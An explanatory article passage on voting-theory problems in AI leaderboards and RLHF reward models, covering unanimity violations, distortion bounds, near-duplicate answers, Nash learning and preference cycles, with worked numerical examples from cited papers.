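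An overall ranking is also more precise than separate rankings, and it gives developers fewer first places to advertise. If ten models are equally good, each has an 88% chance of coming first by luck in at least one of 20 independent rankings. For a public leaderboard, the sensible default is one main ranking with stated weights for each group, plus separate rankings for the few languages and tasks with enough votes. A reader with an unusual need should trust a well-supported separate ranking over the main one.

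Other formats suit people who don't have to settle on a single model. Prompt-level predictions work best for a service that can send each request to a different model. A robust lottery is better when the service knows a few broad groups of users and wants an acceptable result for all of them, though each group needs enough votes to give reliable margins.

Local stability suits an organisation that wants to offer its staff a menu of three or four models. The organisation can identify its users and ask each of them for a few dozen comparisons, which Arena can't easily do. Without local stability, such a small menu could leave a large group with no model it likes, as a menu of A, B and C would for the 40% who prefer F.

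## Combining comparisons into a reward model for training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model with a reward model fitted to votes, usually from human annotators. The reward model, usually fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula, is a voting rule whose candidates are answers instead of AI models.

### How answers differ from models as candidates

Arena's text table has 427 candidates, but a single prompt has practically unlimited possible answers. Many judged answers appear in only one comparison, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has judged. It does this by turning each answer into a list of numbers, called features. The simplest kind of reward model, a linear reward, multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results.

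A linear reward can't express every ranking. Suppose three answers differ only in length. A linear reward can rank the longest or the shortest first, but never the middle one, even if every annotator prefers it. Real reward models have far more features, often taken from a language model's internal representations, but still far fewer than there are possible answers.

Training also makes it matter much more which answer ranks first. Maura-Rivero and colleagues compare a language model before RLHF to a rule that picks a person at random, with more weight on people who write more, and gives that person's favourite answer. Training on a reward shifts probability towards the highest-scoring answer. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the trained model close to the original, which limits the shift but does not eliminate it.

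### When the reward reverses a unanimous preference

If each answer can have its own score and every annotator compares every pair, Bradley-Terry satisfies unanimity, meaning that it ranks one answer above another whenever all annotators prefer it. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fitted linear reward can violate unanimity, even if each annotator ranks all the answers. The result covers Bradley-Terry and every other standard convex loss.

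Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simpler example of what goes wrong, with just one annotator. Here it is with numbers filled in. The annotator cares about detail, with a weight of 0.5, and clarity, with a weight of 1. The features are measured relative to answer B:

| | Detail | Clarity | Annotator's value | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
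| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

The annotator ranks the answers A, C, B. The squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, and nearly all of the weight is on detail. A differs from both other answers mainly in detail, so these weights give A's two wins a very high probability, but they produce one small error, between B and C. The annotator's own weights, scaled to meet the same constraint, would rank all three answers correctly but fit worse, with a loss of 1.68 instead of 1.34.

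Disagreement between annotators has a similar effect even without a deliberate limit. If two thirds of them prefer A to B, the best-fitting gap between the two scores predicts a 67% win rate, and any larger gap makes the fit worse. Large gaps are therefore penalized, and comparisons that are common or involve big differences in features influence the fit most.

The proof by Ge and colleagues uses two groups of annotators with opposite rankings of three answers. It adds a slightly altered copy of each answer, which barely changes the fitted weights. One copy differs from its original in a way that both groups like but the fitted weights penalise. (The published proof contains an incorrect parameter value, which can be corrected, according to Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*.)

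The same construction violates a second axiom, pairwise majority consistency. This axiom requires the reward to follow the majority ranking whenever the majorities form a ranking without cycles and the reward model can express it. Bradley-Terry fails this axiom even when each answer has its own score, as shown by the earlier examples in which the Condorcet winner came second.

More flexible rewards don't remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. For each such reward model, they construct a set of answers that leads to a violation, though bigger models require more elaborate sets. The proof doesn't show that violations are common on real data.

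Hollender and Kraiczy argue that unanimity matters more when the voters are principles than when they are large groups of annotators, who rarely all agree. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an AI judge compares answers according to written principles, such as which answer is more helpful or less harmful. With only a few principles, unanimous preferences are more likely, and violating unanimity means giving the higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

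### Changing the rule or the data

One possible fix is to count only the majority's choice on each pair. Ge and colleagues proved that this satisfies pairwise majority consistency for linear rewards but not unanimity, which no linear rule can guarantee if it depends only on which side has the majority. When the features make it impossible to follow every majority, such a rule has to override one, and because it treats a 51% majority the same as a 100% one, it may override a unanimous preference.

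They therefore propose a rule with a long name, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, which keeps track of unanimous preferences separately:

1. Require the ranking to respect every unanimous preference.
2. Count how many other answers each answer beats by majority.
3. Put in first place the answer with the highest count that some linear reward could rank first without breaking the requirement.
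4. Fill second place in the same way, given the choice for first, and continue down the list.

The rule meets both axioms. It also ranks an answer first if a majority of annotators do, and an answer ranked first stays first if it gains support. But the rule requires the majority preference on every pair, which is unrealistic when most answers appear in one comparison. It also assumes that a linear reward can reproduce each annotator's ranking. Without that assumption, the rule may return nothing, because there may be no ranking that respects all the unanimous preferences.

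Hollender and Kraiczy keep the standard fit but change the data. If the comparisons cover all directions in feature space evenly and all the feature differences have the same length, the best fit never reverses a unanimous preference. This is because each annotator's loss then depends only on the size of the fitted weights and their angle to the annotator's own weights. If a fit reversed a unanimous preference, tilting its weights towards that preference without changing their size would bring them closer to every annotator's weights and reduce the loss.

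Developers can easily make all the differences equally long, but covering every direction evenly would take reweighting or new comparisons. Majority consistency still fails under these conditions, although Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is always desirable. A compromise may be better if 51% of annotators have one set of weights and 49% another, because the axiom requires the reward to follow the larger group completely, and to follow the other group instead if two annotators in a hundred change their minds.

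The ordinary fit does respect majorities if each answer has its own score, every pair gets the same number of votes, and strong stochastic transitivity holds. Under strong stochastic transitivity, an answer that beats another also does at least as well against every third answer, so its average win rate is at least as high.

Hollender and Kraiczy note that in 2025 Xiao and colleagues analysed another case, in which only one annotator judges each pair. If these votes contain no cycle, a flexible enough reward model can score the winner of each pair above the loser, so it agrees with every recorded majority. This guarantee is weak because each recorded majority is one person's vote. If 60% of people prefer A to B, the single vote will favour B 40% of the time.

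Xiao and colleagues also proposed changing the loss. As Nasipuri and colleagues describe it, the new loss counts only the majority's choice on each pair and produces the Copeland order. It does so because Bradley-Terry ranks answers by total wins, and each answer now has one win for every rival it beats. If the form of the reward is unrestricted, the new loss meets both axioms.

To measure how often a linear reward breaks the axioms, Nasipuri and colleagues used rankings from the Habermas Machine, an experiment in which groups of five people ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. They sampled 500 of these sets of rankings. The standard fit reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. Their method, which penalises such reversals directly, reduced these figures to 0.4% and 1.7%.

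This comparison favours the new method, because the researchers counted reversals on the same rankings they had used to fit the rewards. A method designed to avoid reversals can easily do so when it has 768 weights to fit to 3,000 pairs. The result shows that a linear reward could have agreed with nearly all the majorities in this data, but not that the new reward would rank unseen statements better.

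### Differences between annotators that the votes hide

Annotators may disagree because they have different needs or followed different instructions. If the data don't record these differences, a reward model treats them as noise. *Distributional Preference Learning*, the paper that connected reward models to the Borda count, calls these unrecorded differences "hidden context". It suggests predicting a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide range can reveal disagreement.

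Procaccia and colleagues proved that votes can say very little about the average strength of preferences, even with only two types of annotator and unlimited data. In their proof, two populations each contain two equally common types. The table uses one version of it, with the strength of preference converted to Elo points:

| | Type 1's lead for B | Type 2's lead for B | Average lead | Votes for B |
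|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 67% |
| Population 2 | 1,200 | −120 | 540 | 67% |

Both populations produce the same votes, so any method must give them the same reward. Strengthening type 1's preference further raises the average without limit but hardly changes the votes, because type 1 already chooses B almost every time. The reward any method returns can therefore be arbitrarily far from the true average for some population.

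B is ahead in both rows, but when the groups are unequal in size, even the order can be wrong. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer B by 520 points and 30% prefer A by 1,800. B gets 67% of the votes, but the average preference favours A by about 176 points.

These examples measure the strength of a preference by how consistently someone chooses the same answer, which is questionable because people can be perfectly consistent about things they barely care about. The result also assumes that nobody knows which votes came from the same person. A developer that records annotators' identities and collects many votes from each could distinguish the two populations in the table, because type 1 would choose B almost every time.

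### How much average satisfaction a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how bad the outcome can be for the average user. Each user $i$ has a utility $u_i(x)$ between 0 and 1 for each answer $x$, and prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u_i(x) - u_i(y))}}$$

A larger $\beta$ means users choose more consistently. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any permitted outcome could give to the average utility the method achieves, so a perfect method would have a distortion of 1.

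Some distortion is unavoidable, because an intense preference affects the votes less than it should. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and 20% of users have utility 1 for answer A and 0 for every other answer, while the remaining 80% have utility 0 for A and 0.1 for every other answer. The minority picks A 99% of the time and the majority 38% of the time, so A gets about half the votes against each other answer. The other answers also tie with each other. If each user casts one vote, no rule can identify A as the best answer, even though its average utility is 0.20 and that of the others is 0.08.

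In the worst case of this kind, every rule has a distortion of at least

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

which is about 2.5 for $\beta = 5$. If users cast several votes each, the same bound applies to any rule that gives little probability to an answer that loses to all others.

Maximal lotteries achieve exactly $D$, so no rule can guarantee a better result from single votes. Because the lottery doesn't lose on average to the answer with the highest average utility, its average utility is at least $1/D$ of the best possible.

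The Borda count, and therefore RLHF without a penalty for moving away from the original model, has a distortion between roughly $\beta$ and $D^2$ when $\beta$ is large. For $\beta = 5$, $D^2$ is about 6.4. The guarantee is weaker because a high Borda count only shows that an answer does well on average against its rivals, and the proof loses a factor of $D$ twice.

RLHF can do much worse when the trained model has to stay close to the original. This example follows the proof by Gölz and colleagues, again with $\beta = 5$:

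| | Majority (97%) | Minority (3%) | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.194 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.030 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.970 |

Suppose response A beats response B with 71% of the vote. Response C easily beats both, but B gets slightly more of the vote against C (3.6%) than A does (3.2%). If almost all the comparisons involve C, Bradley-Terry gives B a higher score than A. Suppose also that the original model almost never produces C, and the limit on how much training can change the model keeps C rare. RLHF then trains the model to produce B, even though B's average utility is less than a sixth of A's.

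In this setting, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$, and it is unbounded if the choice of pairs can also be skewed. The same bounds apply to direct preference optimization, which skips the separate reward model. Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a model to win direct comparisons, has a distortion of at most $D$ in all these cases.

These are worst cases, so they don't show how much RLHF loses in practice. The exponential result also depends on a mismatch between the answers annotators compare and the answers the model produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open what happens when the two match. Until that is settled, it makes sense to collect votes on answers from the model being trained, or at least to check how many votes annotators have cast between its likely answers.

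Gölz and colleagues also apply their results to Arena, since it uses the same formula. They warn that showing new and leading models more often could increase the distortion. Arena later decided to weight pairs about equally, which should reduce that risk.

### Near-duplicate answers

Language models often give several versions of the same answer, so training data contain many near-duplicates. Procaccia and colleagues call a fitting method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer very similar to an existing one barely changes any reward. More exactly, for any tolerance $\delta$ there must be a distance $\epsilon$ such that adding an answer within $\epsilon$ of an existing one changes no reward by more than $\delta$, and the two answers get rewards within $\delta$ of each other.

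The standard fit fails even with an exact copy. In their example, 40% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, another 30% rank them C, A, B, and the rest rank them B, C, A. Each annotator usually votes for the answer they rank higher, with odds of 10 to 1 between neighbours. The table adds up each answer's win rates, counting half a win against itself:

| | Before | After copying C |
|---|---|---|
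| A | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| B | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| C | 1.41 | 1.91 |

B overtakes A because B wins 64% of its votes against C, while A wins 45%. In training, the copy would change which answer the AI model learns to give.

A developer could merge exact copies before fitting, but not answers that differ by a few words. Procaccia and colleagues instead give each answer $x$ a weight $w_x$, equal to the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to $x$ than to any other answer in the data. The weighted fit minimises

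$$-\sum_{x,y} w_x w_y\, p_{xy} \log\frac{e^{r_x}}{e^{r_x} + e^{r_y}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x w_x r_x^2$$

where $p_{xy}$ is the share of votes that $x$ wins against $y$, $r_x$ is its reward, and the last term penalises extreme rewards. Similar answers divide a region of the space between them, so they also divide its weight.

For example, suppose the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), with weights 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an answer at (0.9, 1) reduces the weight of the nearby answer at (1, 1) to 0.025, and the new answer gets 0.395. The other two weights fall only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. These two weights change less the closer the new answer is to (1, 1).

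The weighted fit is provably robust to approximate clones under two assumptions. Each annotator's opinion must change only gradually as an answer changes, and the votes must reflect the true win rates. The first assumption can fail for text, because adding the word "not" may reverse an answer's meaning while leaving its features almost the same.

Another test of the method used the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions that focused on food, art or romance, and played three types of annotator with different tastes. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which were similar to the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons. With the standard fit, adding the restaurant descriptions changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted fit, the average reward for each topic stayed roughly the same.

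This test was small, and its simulated annotators had tastes that closely followed the theoretical example, so it provides little evidence of how often near-duplicates cause problems in practice. The weights also depend on what counts as a possible answer. The main test counted every point in a cube in a space with up to 1,500 dimensions, and most of those points probably don't correspond to any sensible description of Paris. A narrower definition gave similar results.

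### Training against a preference model

Nash learning replaces the reward model with a preference model, which reads two answers and predicts the chance that a person would prefer the first. This allows it to represent cycles, which a single score per answer can't do. The AI model then learns to win as often as possible against the strongest opponent. If $\pi(a)$ is its probability of giving answer $a$, and $\pi'$ is the opponent's strategy, the goal is

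$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} \sum_{a,b} \pi(a)\, P(a \succ b)\, \pi'(b)$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the predicted chance that a person prefers $a$ to $b$. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that the solution is a maximal lottery over answers, as long as people with no preference choose at random. The win rate in the formula is then one half plus half the margin, so both games have the same best strategies.

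A model can compete against its own answers instead of a separate opponent. In the researchers' self-play method, the current model writes several answers to a prompt, and each answer's reward is its average predicted win rate against the others. The reward therefore depends on what else the model currently tends to say. The model trains on these rewards, and the process repeats. The final result is an even mix of the versions from all rounds.

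They tested this with Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, which had to name a favourite colour. Each dataset contained 2,048 simulated votes:

| Simulated people | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| The same five people without green | Blue, almost always | Blue, almost always |
| Three people whose preferences form a cycle | One arbitrary colour | Each colour about a third of the time |

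The results match the theory, but this was an easy test for self-play. With only three possible answers, the researchers could read the win rates directly from the votes, whereas RLHF first required training a reward model. They also spread a tenth of each self-play training batch evenly across the three colours. For real answers, self-play would depend on a learned preference model, which can be wrong about answers unlike those in its training data.

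Maura-Rivero and colleagues also describe two larger experiments on summarising text. In the study that introduced Nash learning, preference models agreed with human ratings more often than reward models did, and the model trained with Nash learning beat an RLHF baseline. In the second study, another method of this kind, Online IPO, also beat its RLHF baseline. Both studies used PaLM 2, an AI model from Google, to judge the summaries, so these wins don't directly show that people would prefer the winning models' summaries.

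Nash learning doesn't protect minority preferences. If 51% of users prefer formal answers to a prompt and 49% prefer casual ones, a maximal lottery always gives a formal answer. RLHF without a penalty would do the same here.

### Cycles among many answers

No reward can agree with every majority if the majority preferences form a cycle, and a cycle becomes more likely as the number of answers grows. With three random rankings, any given group of three answers has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle. A hundred answers contain 33 separate groups of three, so the chance of a cycle is at least about 85%. With 300 answers it is over 99%. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves more generally that the chance of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

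Most real annotators will prefer a correct answer to a wrong one instead of ranking at random, and this rules out many cycles. Xing found a small cyclic part in Arena's votes, but those votes compared whole models over many prompts, so they don't establish how common cycles are among answers to a single prompt. GPT-4-Turbo occasionally produced cycles when judging answers to a single instruction, which is more direct evidence, though it comes from an AI judge.

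Many cycles would also do no harm, such as a cycle among bad answers when some other answer beats them all. Maura-Rivero and colleagues expect that for a request such as a summary of the French Revolution, no single answer will beat every other, but a group of good summaries will beat everything outside the group. A maximal lottery selects only from that group. RLHF may produce only one answer from the group, which reduces variety but is harmless if the group's answers are all good, or it may produce an answer from outside the group.

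### Methods in use and proposals

RLHF with a Bradley-Terry reward model is the best documented of these methods. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite 2023 publications from Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to show that it is widely used. Anthropic has also published Constitutional AI, and reported that it made answers less harmful than RLHF did at the same level of helpfulness. Both methods may have changed considerably since those publications.

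The Copeland-based rule from Ge and colleagues, the weighted fit for similar answers and the method from Nasipuri and colleagues are research proposals, and none of the three papers reports using its method to train a language model. Researchers have trained language models with Nash learning and self-play, but those experiments don't establish whether any company uses either method for its released models.

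A developer can check for some of these problems without replacing RLHF. If several annotators judged the same pairs, the developer can hold some of those pairs out of training and count how often the reward model reverses a unanimous choice. The developer can also remove groups of similar answers, refit the reward model and see whether the top-ranked answer changes.
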